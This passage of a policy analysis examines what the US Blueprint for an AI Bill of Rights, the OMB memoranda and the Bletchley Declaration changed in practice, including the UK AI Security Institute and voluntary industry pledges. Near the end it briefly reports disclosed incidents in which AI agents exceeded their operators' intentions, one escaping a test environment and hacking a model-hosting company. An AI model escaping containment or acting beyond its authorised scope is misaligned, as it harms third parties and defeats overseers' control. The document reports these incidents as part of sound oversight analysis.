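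Greco feared that the Blueprint's exemption for police would become entrenched. His fear would look justified if the binding rules the White House later wrote for agencies also exempted the police, but if those rules covered them, the disclaimer did less lasting damage than he expected.

Testing the Chamber's warning would require enacting the Blueprint's broad definition and counting the products that companies then withdrew or delayed. Finding one organisation that could not comply with both texts at once would be enough to support the charge of contradiction.

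An audience member at Brookings recalled that the 1973 government report on computer records had led almost immediately to the Privacy Act of 1974, and he thought Congress could now act on the Blueprint in the same way. On that timetable, a comparable law would have passed by about March 2024.

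## What did the Blueprint change in practice?

*Who Followed the Blueprint?*, a study by Darren Lage, Riley Pruitt and Jason Ross Arnold of Virginia Commonwealth University, searched the public records of 15 federal departments for the Blueprint's effects in roughly the first year after its release. Five departments (Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs) mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve, including those five, did work that matched at least one of its principles. The study concluded that the Blueprint's impact on the departments was "limited to non-existent".

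The figure of twelve is slightly uncertain, since its source names only two exceptions, Interior and Transportation, and later describes Transportation as the only one lagging behind. The figure is also weak evidence of the Blueprint's influence, because a department can do work that matches a principle without anyone there having read the document. Much of this work had started earlier. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had an AI strategy by January 2021 and a playbook covering fairness, transparency and privacy by that September. The Energy Department released a risk playbook in August 2022, two months before the Blueprint.

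One earlier cause was Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. It required the catalogue of AI uses that most departments had filled in with the bare minimum. It also set principles for AI in the federal government outside defence and national security, and required agencies to bring their systems into line or retire them. Unlike the Blueprint, the order required agencies to respond. The Treasury, for example, appointed a Responsible AI Official in December 2022 under its plan for complying with the order. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was another likely cause, since it made the public worry about AI within weeks.

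The researchers concede that their method could miss much of the influence. An official who takes an idea from an advisory paper has no reason to cite it, while an agency that carries out an executive order usually has to report doing so. A search of public records will therefore find the effects of executive orders more easily than those of advisory papers, and interviews might have turned up more influence.

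The researchers also searched departments but not independent agencies. This is a serious gap, because the White House relied on three independent agencies (the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau) when it announced what the government was doing about automated systems. The timing was also unlucky, because the researchers began work in October 2023 and President Biden signed the order that made the most use of the Blueprint on the 30th of that month.

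So the study is good evidence that departments did not treat the Blueprint as an instruction, but much weaker evidence that nobody used it.

### Six actions announced with the Blueprint

On the day OSTP released the Blueprint, the White House published a list of federal actions that it said would advance the document. Tracking six of them to their outcomes gives a more concrete test of the Blueprint's effect, although the Blueprint did not necessarily cause the actions on the list, some of which were already finished.

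| Action | Stage in October 2022 | Was it completed? | Did it bind anyone? | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Department paper for workers | Published | Yes | No | Uncertain; the department took down other AI guidance in January 2025 |
| Employment commission guidance on disability | Published in May 2022 | Yes | No | Removed |
| Federal Trade Commission rules on commercial surveillance | Early consultation | No | No | No rule to enforce |
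| Health department rule on clinical algorithms | Proposed | Yes, May 2024 | Yes | In force |
| Housing department guidance on tenant screening | Promised | Yes, April 2024 | No | Not on either published list of withdrawals |
| Rule on automated property valuation | Promised | Yes, August 2024 | Yes | Took effect in October 2025 |

The Labor Department's paper, *What the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights Means for Workers*, is the only one of the six that clearly would not have existed without the Blueprint. The paper imposed no duties. Alongside it, the White House promised tougher enforcement of rules that already required employers to report some surveillance of workers who were organising.

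The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disability guidance, which warned about hiring software, came out five months before the Blueprint, so the Blueprint cannot have caused it. Cullen (2025), in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, reported that the commission removed many AI documents from its website on 27 January 2025, a week after President Trump returned to office, and that the Labor Department also took down its advice on AI and workplace discrimination. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) confirms that the disability guidance was among the documents the commission removed. One page on AI and disability remained, but the National Law Review found little on it except a video and broken links.

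Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) traces these removals to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order required agencies to review their actions under Biden's 2023 order on AI and suspend any that were inconsistent with a new policy of American "AI dominance". The disability guidance predated Biden's order by 17 months, so the review did not strictly cover it, but the commission was free to take down its own advice anyway.

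The Americans with Disabilities Act did not change, and a rejected applicant can still use it. But she has lost a web page, and according to Seyfarth, the commission also eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, who would work out whether a hiring tool was rejecting one group more than another.

### The tenant-screening guidance

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) took 18 months to deliver the guidance the White House had promised for renters. HUD (2024) announced it on 2 May 2024, with a second document on housing advertisements. Both documents are dated 29 April.

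Biden's order of 30 October 2023 gave HUD 180 days to issue guidance on these two subjects. The period ended on Saturday 27 April 2024, and HUD dated its documents the following Monday. HUD seems to have finished the work because of the order's deadline rather than the 2022 promise, though the task in the order may well have come from the 2022 list.

NCLC's *New Guidance Suggests Remedies for Tenant Screening Practices* describes HUD's advice that landlords publish their screening criteria, make their own decision even when a report recommends refusal, and let applicants dispute negative records. Under the guidance, a refusal letter should state which standard the applicant missed and by how much. Screening companies that use complex models should choose interpretable ones, especially where this sacrifices little accuracy, and should check that the models predict how tenants behave. HUD added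 that it knew of no study showing that credit scores predict a successful tenancy.

A landlord who followed all this would satisfy much of the Blueprint. Unlike the Blueprint, the guidance was backed by the Fair Housing Act, under which tenants can sue both landlords and screening companies. Ignoring the guidance was not itself unlawful, but NCLC points out that it could be relevant in such a lawsuit.

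HUD began withdrawing guidance in September 2025 with a memorandum to staff and partner agencies, *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents* (Gibbs, 2025). The memorandum gave much the same reasons as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had given for its own withdrawals that May. It listed the advertising guidance but not the companion guidance on tenant screening. The tenant-screening guidance is also missing from HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026), which published the withdrawals in April, and from the 13 further documents that *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) listed in July.

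The screening guidance's absence from those lists does not prove that HUD still stands by it, and its basis in other HUD policy has weakened. The July list includes HUD's 2016 guidance on criminal records, which a good part of the 2024 text covers. The screening guidance also relies heavily on disparate impact. In January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate impact regulations, and in August it still described the removal as a proposal.

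Renters may not have noticed much difference in any case. GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that federal agencies generally do not monitor screening tools directly, but act on complaints or bring cases under broader laws. Between January 2019 and September 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening, of which about 17,200 concerned inaccurate information.

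### The rules, finished and unfinished

The Federal Trade Commission's project could have reached the most companies, since it concerned how businesses in general collect and use personal data. In August 2022 the commission asked the public whether it should write rules on commercial surveillance, including algorithmic discrimination. By law, the commission must also publish a proposed rule and offer an opportunity for a hearing before it can adopt a final one. It had not published a proposal when its leadership changed in January 2025, so companies never had a rule to comply with.

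HHS did finish its rule. The department proposed it on 4 August 2022, two months before the Blueprint, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The final version of May 2024 covers "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they are automated, so it applies to the hospital triage tool even if the hospital works out the ranking on paper. Covered programmes must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age, disability or certain other characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The American College of Radiology told its members they had until 1 May 2025 to comply.

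Crowell & Moring's *HHS Finalizes Long-Awaited Nondiscrimination Regulations* describes the AI provisions as a response to Biden's 2023 order and to comments on the original proposal. The proposal came before the Blueprint and the order came after it, which leaves little about the provisions that the Blueprint could explain.

The duty to search for tools that use race as an input also has a gap. OSTP's technical companion to the Blueprint describes an algorithm that gave Black patients lower priority based on their past spending, without using race as an input. A hospital's search would probably miss it, and patients would have to rely on the rule's general ban on discrimination.

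That rule has survived a lawsuit and a change of government. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out the parts that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among those affected. In a press release of 1 June 2026, HHS said it would keep enforcing the protections for race, age, disability and the other grounds. It is unclear how energetically it will do so. The American College of Radiology had already noted that the department was reorganising and had removed several online compliance resources.

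The last of the six concerned automated valuation models, software that estimates house values. In 2010, Congress ordered regulators to set quality standards for these models. It named four, including ones on data manipulation and conflicts of interest, and let the regulators add others. Six federal agencies used that power to add a fifth, requiring mortgage lenders and firms that package mortgages for investors to have controls designed to ensure that their valuations comply with nondiscrimination law. The agencies published the final rule in August 2024, and it took effect on 1 October 2025.

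The idea of a nondiscrimination standard also predated the Blueprint. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau raised it in February 2022, and a White House task force on appraisals endorsed it the next month.

### Did the binding rules outlive the guidance?

Both completed rules took effect under an administration that disliked much of its predecessor's work. The commission's disability guidance, HUD's advertising guidance and the Bureau's circulars on credit models are gone, but the tenant-screening guidance may still stand.

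This is a small group, though, and agencies did not choose at random which subjects got a rule and which got advice. Regulators write rules where they have a clear statute and expect to be able to defend the result, so these rules might have been more durable for reasons that have little to do with their form. Rulemaking also carries the risk of never being finished, as the Federal Trade Commission's experience shows. Guidance can be finished in months, and even if it lasts only two years, it may do more than a rule that is never completed.

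A binding rule can also weaken after an agency adopts it. The valuation rule requires compliance with applicable nondiscrimination law, which narrowed in 2026 when the Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending regulation. Something similar may have happened in health care. On 23 July 2026 HHS (2026) announced the end of disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI, so a hospital whose software unintentionally disadvantages Black patients may now have a better defence, even though HHS has not changed its rule on decision tools.

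HHS made that change without first asking for public comments, and it took effect at once, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The slow procedure that normally protects a binding rule therefore did not protect this one.

### The order and the budget office's memorandum

The clearest evidence that the Blueprint mattered is in Executive Order 14110 on AI, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, to require minimum safeguards wherever the government's own AI affected people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, these were to include practices the order describes as "derived from" the Blueprint and NIST's risk framework, such as consulting the public, reducing algorithmic discrimination, giving notice, monitoring systems in use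 and offering human consideration of adverse decisions.

The president named the Blueprint as the source, so the connection is much more than a resemblance. The order put part of the Blueprint into an instruction that agencies had to obey, though Lage and his colleagues may be right to worry that documents like it were drawing attention away from the Blueprint.

OMB carried out the instruction in memorandum M-24-10, issued on 28 March 2024. Congress had still not turned the Blueprint into a law like the Privacy Act, and the memorandum was the closest the government came to doing so.

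The memorandum applied to "rights-impacting" AI, defined by its effect on people's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. These categories nearly match the three in the Blueprint's scope test, but OMB's definition was narrower because a system had to be AI and its output had to be a principal basis for the decision. A simple formula, or a score that an official gave little weight, could fall outside it. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the safeguards or stop using the system, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

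It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. NIST's framework already covered testing, monitoring and bias, and Biden's staff might have written similar requirements from that alone. The requirement most likely to have come from the Blueprint is OMB's instruction that agencies let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable. The Blueprint had made human alternatives one of its five principles, while NIST had given them far less prominence.

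The OMB memorandum covered federal police, though not intelligence agencies or national security systems. It presumed that many police uses of AI, including facial recognition and software that identifies suspects, affected people's rights. This counts against Jerome Greco's fear that the police exemption in the Blueprint's disclaimer would become entrenched. But the memorandum would have done little for his clients in New York, because it did not bind city police.

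### What survived in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The memorandum did not lapse automatically, because Congress had separately required OMB to issue guidance on federal AI. Executive Order 14179 then directed OMB to revise it. OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. Although its title is about accelerating the government's use of AI, it kept some of the old safeguards.

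| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Assessment of likely impacts | Required | Required, including effects on privacy and civil rights |
| Independent evaluation | A separate requirement | A review within the agency, as part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring in use | Required | Required |
| Training and human oversight | Required | Required |
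| Consultation | With affected communities | With end users and the public, where appropriate |
| Checking for and reducing disparities between groups | Required | No separate requirement |
| Telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | No separate requirement |
| Human review and appeal | Required | Required, where appropriate |
| Opting out in favour of a human being | Required where practicable | Dropped |

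OMB merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single "high-impact" category and gave agencies a year to put the safeguards in place. Many law enforcement uses stayed on the list of those presumed to be high-impact.

The practices that survived are mainly those any careful engineer would want, such as testing the system, monitoring it and training staff. The Blueprint shares these practices with NIST's framework and with Trump's 2020 order, which neither president revoked. The losses were in the principles about discrimination, notice and human alternatives, with the important exception of human review. If an agency refuses a veteran's claim with the help of AI, he should still be able to have a person review the decision. But the agency no longer has a separate duty to tell him that AI was involved, and he is unlikely to appeal against its use if he doesn't know about it.

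Enforcement is weak under both memoranda, because each lets an agency's own chief AI officer waive a safeguard and neither gives members of the public the right to sue. Agencies had to meet the first memorandum's requirements by December 2024, and OMB replaced them only four months later.

### Borrowed wording in state bills

Several state legislatures referred to the Blueprint by name. In 2023 California's legislature affirmed its commitment to the Blueprint's principles in Senate Concurrent Resolution 17, which has no legal force. Connecticut went slightly further that year with Public Act 23-16, a binding law that set up a working group. The group's tasks included making recommendations on a state AI bill of rights based on the Blueprint, but the Act did not require the state to adopt one.

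The clearest case of copying is New York's Assembly Bill 8129, introduced in 2023 as the "New York artificial intelligence bill of rights". It follows the Blueprint's principles in order and turns its recommendations into requirements. Where OSTP wrote that "you should not face discrimination by algorithms", the bill provides that no New York resident *shall* face it. The bill also keeps phrases that work as advice but give a court very little to apply, such as designing systems "in an equitable way". The legislature did not pass the bill in that session.

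A single definition travelled further than the five principles did:

| Text | Core of its definition of algorithmic discrimination |
|---|---|
| Blueprint (2022) | "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" |
| California Assembly Bill 331 (2023) | "unjustified differential treatment or impacts disfavoring people" |
| Colorado Senate Bill 24-205 (2024) | "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors" a person or group |

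The wording of California's bill almost certainly comes from the Blueprint. "Algorithmic discrimination" was already a common term, but two drafters are unlikely to have independently written "impacts disfavoring people" followed by much the same list of protected characteristics. That bill failed. Colorado's passed, but its definition seems less closely related to the Blueprint's and could have come from other states' bills. It also uses "unlawful" where OSTP used "unjustified", which ties the definition to existing discrimination law, whereas OSTP's wording could cover treatment that no statute forbids.

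Other similarities, whether in title or content, do not show that the Blueprint influenced a proposal. An Oklahoma bill of 2024 and a proposal by Florida's governor in December 2025 both used the title "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", but the Oklahoma bill was largely about people's right to know when they are dealing with a machine or its products, and the Florida proposal covered matters such as children's use of chatbots. In December 2021, before the Blueprint was published, the District of Columbia's attorney general proposed a bill with similar content, which would have required companies to audit their algorithms for discrimination and explain adverse decisions.

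## What did the Bletchley Declaration change in practice?

The gap between what the Declaration and the Blueprint achieved is smaller than it first appears. Since November 2023, governments have set up institutes to test AI models, linked them in a network, backed a regular scientific report and held three more summits. But Britain was already building its institute before the 28 countries agreed the text, and much of the rest grew out of other documents from the same two days. The Declaration contributed most clearly to the scientific report, though that also had other causes.

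### The summit's side documents

The participating governments agreed on the Declaration as a joint text. The other documents are all statements by the British government, as chair, of what it understood the participants to have agreed, so they are even further from being promises by the participants.

According to the UK government, the governments at the smaller meeting on the second day described their role in outside testing, in the statement on safety testing, as covering models "developed within their countries". This limit is awkward for Britain because American companies build most of the models it wants to test. The governments also planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public testing, exchange staff and work towards shared methods.

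A second statement, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), announced an international report on the abilities and risks of frontier AI. The chair's summary is Britain's account of the whole summit. Britain also published notes on each day's roundtables, beginning with the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), and said that it did so as chair and that the notes were not UK policy.

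These distinctions matter most for what the AI companies promised. In the testing statement, no company promises to give access to its models for tests before release. The developers acknowledge a responsibility to test their own models, and they join the governments in recognising the importance of collaborating on tests. The promise is in the chair's summary, where the UK government recorded that the companies would support independent testing of their next models and welcomed their commitments to work with its institute. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, described the testing statement differently to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee six days after the summit ended. According to the transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he said that all nine developers had signed up (he seems to have counted Google and Google DeepMind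 as one), and that anyone who read the statement would see that they had agreed to give access for tests before release.

The promise had become firmer still by 2024. In UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*, Greg Clark, who chaired the committee that questioned Clifford, said the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute".

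### What followed each resolution

| The governments resolved to | What followed | Position in late 2026 | Did the Declaration cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate on the whole range of AI's risks | More work at the United Nations, the OECD and elsewhere | Continuing | Probably not. These bodies were already at work. |
| Intensify cooperation on frontier AI and include more countries | British and US institutes, then a network of institutes | All three continue under new names | Mostly not. The institutes came first, and the network has a closer ancestor in the testing statement. |
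| Support an inclusive network of research on frontier AI safety | The International AI Safety Report | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Partly. Britain tied the report to the Declaration. |
| Sustain a global dialogue and continue research | Summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) | Switzerland is due to host the next in 2027 | Partly. The hosts volunteered at the same summit. |

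The first resolution is so broad that almost any foreign aid involving computers would fit it, which makes it nearly impossible to trace a particular action to it. The chair's summary mentions an £80 million programme for AI in Africa that fits the resolution, which Britain and Canada announced with the United States, the Gates Foundation and others.

The summits are easier to judge. Clifford listed the agreement to hold two more as a separate achievement from the Declaration. The first was to follow after six months, because the organisers worried that a yearly meeting would be too slow for the technology. Aaron Bell, an MP on the committee, asked whether the later summits would still be about safety. Clifford replied that the hosts would decide, though they had accepted on the understanding that this was the AI safety summit. France then named its meeting the AI Action Summit, and India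 named its own the AI Impact Summit. The governments have continued the dialogue, as they resolved to, but its focus has moved somewhat away from safety.

### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. Independent academics would write it, advised by a panel of representatives from the participating countries, and the British government would supply the secretariat. The academics would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. That restriction probably helped governments with very different views on regulation support the same report.

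Bell doubted that 28 countries could agree on a report before it went out of date. Clifford thought the six-month deadline would solve this, since the report would appear just before the next generation of models. Both were partly right. An interim edition came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, but the first full report did not appear until January 2025. Short updates between editions began in late 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with AI development.

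The British government said the report "comes as part of the commitment" in the Declaration to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. No other result of the summit is linked so directly to the text. Still, it is unclear whether the report needed the Declaration. Britain had circulated the idea with the October draft, so both came out of the same negotiation. Ursula von der Leyen had also called for something similar before the summit, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. And Mexico is listed in the statement on the report but not in the Declaration. Britain could have paid for a report and hired Bengio without any Declaration, but it would have had more trouble getting China and the United States to back the project. Both had just accepted the need for shared evidence in the Declaration, which must have made their support easier to win.

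### The institutes and their network

In September 2026 the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the AI Security Institute "grew out of the commitments made at Bletchley Park in 2023".

Work on the UK's AI Safety Institute began before the Bletchley Declaration. Emran Mian, a senior official, told MPs that it had started about six months earlier, when Ian Hogarth arrived to chair what was then the Foundation Model Taskforce. Before the summit, the taskforce had recruited researchers from universities and industry, written two progress reports and secured promises of access from the three leading AI companies. Sunak announced on 26 October that he would turn it into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Viscount Camrose, then a minister, also described the institute as the former taskforce in evidence published by the UK Parliament.

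The summit itself sped up the taskforce's work. The taskforce had to have findings ready to present at every roundtable, and Mian called the event "an important test". The government had given the taskforce £100 million for two years and now said it would maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade. The deadline and the budget came from holding the summit, and the taskforce would have had both even if the diplomats had not agreed on a declaration.

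The American institute has a similar history. Mian said the US government had confirmed its plan shortly before the summit, and Vice-President Harris described it in a speech in London on 1 November, the day the governments agreed the Declaration. The institute became part of the Commerce Department. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute, as Rough (2026) records in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

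At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes and similar bodies. The same eleven parties had attended the testing session at Bletchley, where their plans included joint research and common testing methods. This makes the testing statement a much more likely source for the network than the Declaration, whose "internationally inclusive" research network was supposed to be open to everyone. China has never been a member of the network formed at Seoul. That network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

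The Bletchley Declaration includes a resolution to intensify cooperation on frontier AI. Cooperation has increased since 2023, but mainly among governments that already trusted one another, and they did not need the other eighteen countries' agreement to start it.

### The case for the Declaration

Supporters base much of their case for the Declaration on who agreed to it. Clifford called it the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, what its risks are and how countries might deal with them, and stressed that it included both the United States and China. The National (2023) described the summit as a rare Western-hosted meeting attended by both. The two countries had already endorsed common AI principles at the G20 in 2019, but only the Declaration mentioned catastrophe, and neither government had to accept that wording.

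China was absent from the testing session on the second day. Clifford said it took part instead in a parallel meeting of ministers from all 28 countries, chaired by Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, and supported the scientific report. He denied that there had been any disagreement over testing. He said the organisers had always meant to restrict the testing session to "like-minded" countries, because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it.

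That was a fair reason for leaving China out in 2023, but it is weaker now. Chinese developers are publishing more and more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The British committee whose report is discussed at the end of this section warned in November 2026 that such models are easy to adopt, hard to control once released, and could spread widely through the British economy. A testing group without China therefore has no arrangement with the makers of many of the models its members' citizens will use.

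Supporters also argue that institutions grew from the summit. The chronology weakens the argument for crediting the Declaration, but not the summit itself, which gave the taskforce a deadline and brought the eleven testing governments together with the companies. The summit also prompted seven leading developers to publish their safety policies on 27 October, with the British government's encouragement. Clifford's own standard was modest, and he said that in the summer of 2023 the organisers would probably have been happy just to get AI safety on to the international agenda.

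### The critics and the organisers' replies

The organisers largely accepted the criticism that the Declaration was vague. Clifford agreed that it was "not a treaty" and told MPs that the organisers had to keep it "relatively high-level" to find common ground with China. Whether that compromise was worthwhile depends on what the wide membership has achieved since, which is hard to show beyond the scientific report and the summits.

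The complaint about present harms was angrier. On the eve of the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, told Sunak in an open letter that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while a few large companies helped shape the rules. Their concerns included dismissal by algorithm. The Declaration did little to address these concerns, since its brief mention of employment includes nothing about workers' rights or trade unions.

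Mian answered that the split between groups worried about present harms and companies worried about extinction was "massively oversold", and pointed to the civil society organisations on the guest list. Clifford added that one of the institute's presentations had been about bias, and had shown a chatbot giving less ambitious advice to people whose messages suggested they were working class. He thought bias was a safety risk, but admitted that governments still disagreed about how broadly to define safety.

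Clark was not convinced. He read out some of the uses covered by the White House budget office's draft memorandum on federal AI, including tenant screening and facial matching, and asked where the British equivalents were. Mian replied that existing regulators could act under the powers they already had, and that the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, was already doing so. Britain did have a voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use, but Clark said public bodies had produced only six reports under it in more than a year.

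Three years later, the critics look largely right about this. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that the law was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated it. Its examples included AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. This is a failure of British policy more than of the Declaration, which never promised laws on employment. But the critics had feared that ministers would focus elsewhere, and Camrose came close to admitting that they had. He accepted that the emphasis had shifted to safety, and said that much of the government's effort since its spring 2023 policy paper had gone into the taskforce and the summit.

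Industry's prominence is harder to assess. Academic and civil society bodies slightly outnumbered companies on the guest list. But the British government named only governments and ten developers as participants in the testing session, which was about how far governments would check those developers' work. The organisers replied that they could not arrange to test a company's model without the company, and that the institute was meant to stop firms "marking their own homework". Both points are reasonable. Clifford later took a global lobbying role at Anthropic, one of the ten developers, which did not help appearances. Chi Onwurah, Clark's successor as chair, raised the appointment in a letter to Narayan, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She objected to Clifford also remaining chair of a public research funding agency, and did not suggest that he had favoured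 Anthropic in 2023.

### How the voluntary model has worked in Britain

The UK institute is the best test of what Bletchley's voluntary approach can do, because no government body has relied on that approach for longer. The institute has no legal power to make companies hand over a model. Clifford acknowledged this at the start, saying of the companies that "they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

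They did not walk away, and the institute has achieved a lot. It has more than 100 technical specialists. In May 2026 it published tests of how long a cyber task the leading models could reliably finish. That length had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well above the trend. Its two directors also warned Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, in a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he quoted to MPs the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. A government that depended on the companies for its information might never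 have received that warning.

The institute's access to models has been less secure. In 2023 it did not ask for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it thought it could test for most risks by using a model as the public would. In return it got access that the companies did not log, so that its questions could not end up in a later model's training. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that Clark's committee was concerned by accounts in *Politico* that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name the companies that withheld access, which is about the most a government can do without a law.

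By October 2026 ministers were negotiating again. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a royal gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. He announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not say whether it had received that model before its public release. The institute seems to have kept its access, but the need for such talks suggests that it was not entitled to it.

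That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute also disclosed cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, went beyond what their operators intended. In one, agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The institute's incident happened during its own testing, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. It stopped the work, investigated and published the results. Narayan said that existing security practices and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all these incidents.

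These cases are limited evidence that the voluntary system works. Everyone involved admitted what happened, but nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they kept quiet. Onwurah asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

### *Guardrails for growth*

A different committee of MPs, which covers business and trade, answered her second question. It began its inquiry in October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about matters including their work with the institute, as it announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

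The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. The MPs credited voluntary cooperation with making the institute's "invaluable work" possible. But they found that under a voluntary system a company can withhold a new model until its release or keep an incident to itself, and that nobody is obliged to act if official and company assessments of a model's safety differ. The last gap is the most serious, because if the institute concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and its developer disagreed, the developer would decide.

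The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The government has no statutory power to obtain models.
3. Companies' safety claims lack independent verification.
4. Controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
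6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress, and liability is unclear or incomplete.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Ministers could close the first gap immediately by publishing risk thresholds, and companies could voluntarily go some way towards closing the third, fourth and fifth. A power to halt deployment needs legislation, because a company that has only agreed to stop when asked could still refuse. Liability and legal protection for whistleblowers also need legislation.

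The MPs thought one statute would not be enough, so they proposed five approaches that would work together: targeted legislation for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Even all five would have limited reach, because most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British power to demand a model would work best on companies that want to sell in Britain and worst on models that anyone can download.

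The government had published no formal response by early December. Its record makes a quick conversion to binding rules unlikely. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" of the developers of the most powerful models but, as Rough notes, had not done so by October 2026. When an MP asked in May whether voluntary commitments were insufficient, the minister replied, in an answer published by Westminster Brief, that regulations already applied where people use AI and that new powers covered chatbots. In September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The next month he said ministers were looking at whether a cyber security bill then before Parliament could cover the reporting of near misses and the risk of losing control of AI.

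Burnham came closest to a reply on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him in Parliament. The prime minister set out four principles in the exchange, which Byrne (2026) published the same day in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. People must be able to control AI and intervene, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI should serve good ends and be kept from bad actors. He also credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset".

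Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report, and they do on verification and incident reporting. Burnham did not offer a statutory right of access or a power to stop a release. Byrne pressed him on whether the companies would cooperate, and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies were worried and had told him intervention was needed.

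For now, the Prime Minister is asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The G20 usually works through communiqués, so the compact may well be another non-binding text. Byrne's committee is collecting evidence on a global convention instead.

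## Have later voluntary AI pledges been firmer, and have they been kept?

Later pledges have been worded more firmly, mainly because companies now make them as well as governments. The governments at Bletchley mostly affirmed principles and stated intentions. Since then, developers have promised to publish safety frameworks, to hold back models whose risks they cannot control and, in December 2026, to hire auditors by a fixed date. They have kept these promises unevenly. Most companies do what is easy and visible, such as joining a forum or describing what a new model can do. Far fewer show how they protect their models from theft, and at least six of the twenty that agreed to publish a framework for severe risks had not done so by late 2025.

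### The pledges compared

| Pledge | Who agreed | Strongest wording | Precision | Check on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House company commitments (July 2023) | 16 companies by July 2024 | Companies "commit to" most of eight practices | Mixed. Specific on what to test for, vague on "protecting children". | None, though companies promised public reports on their models |
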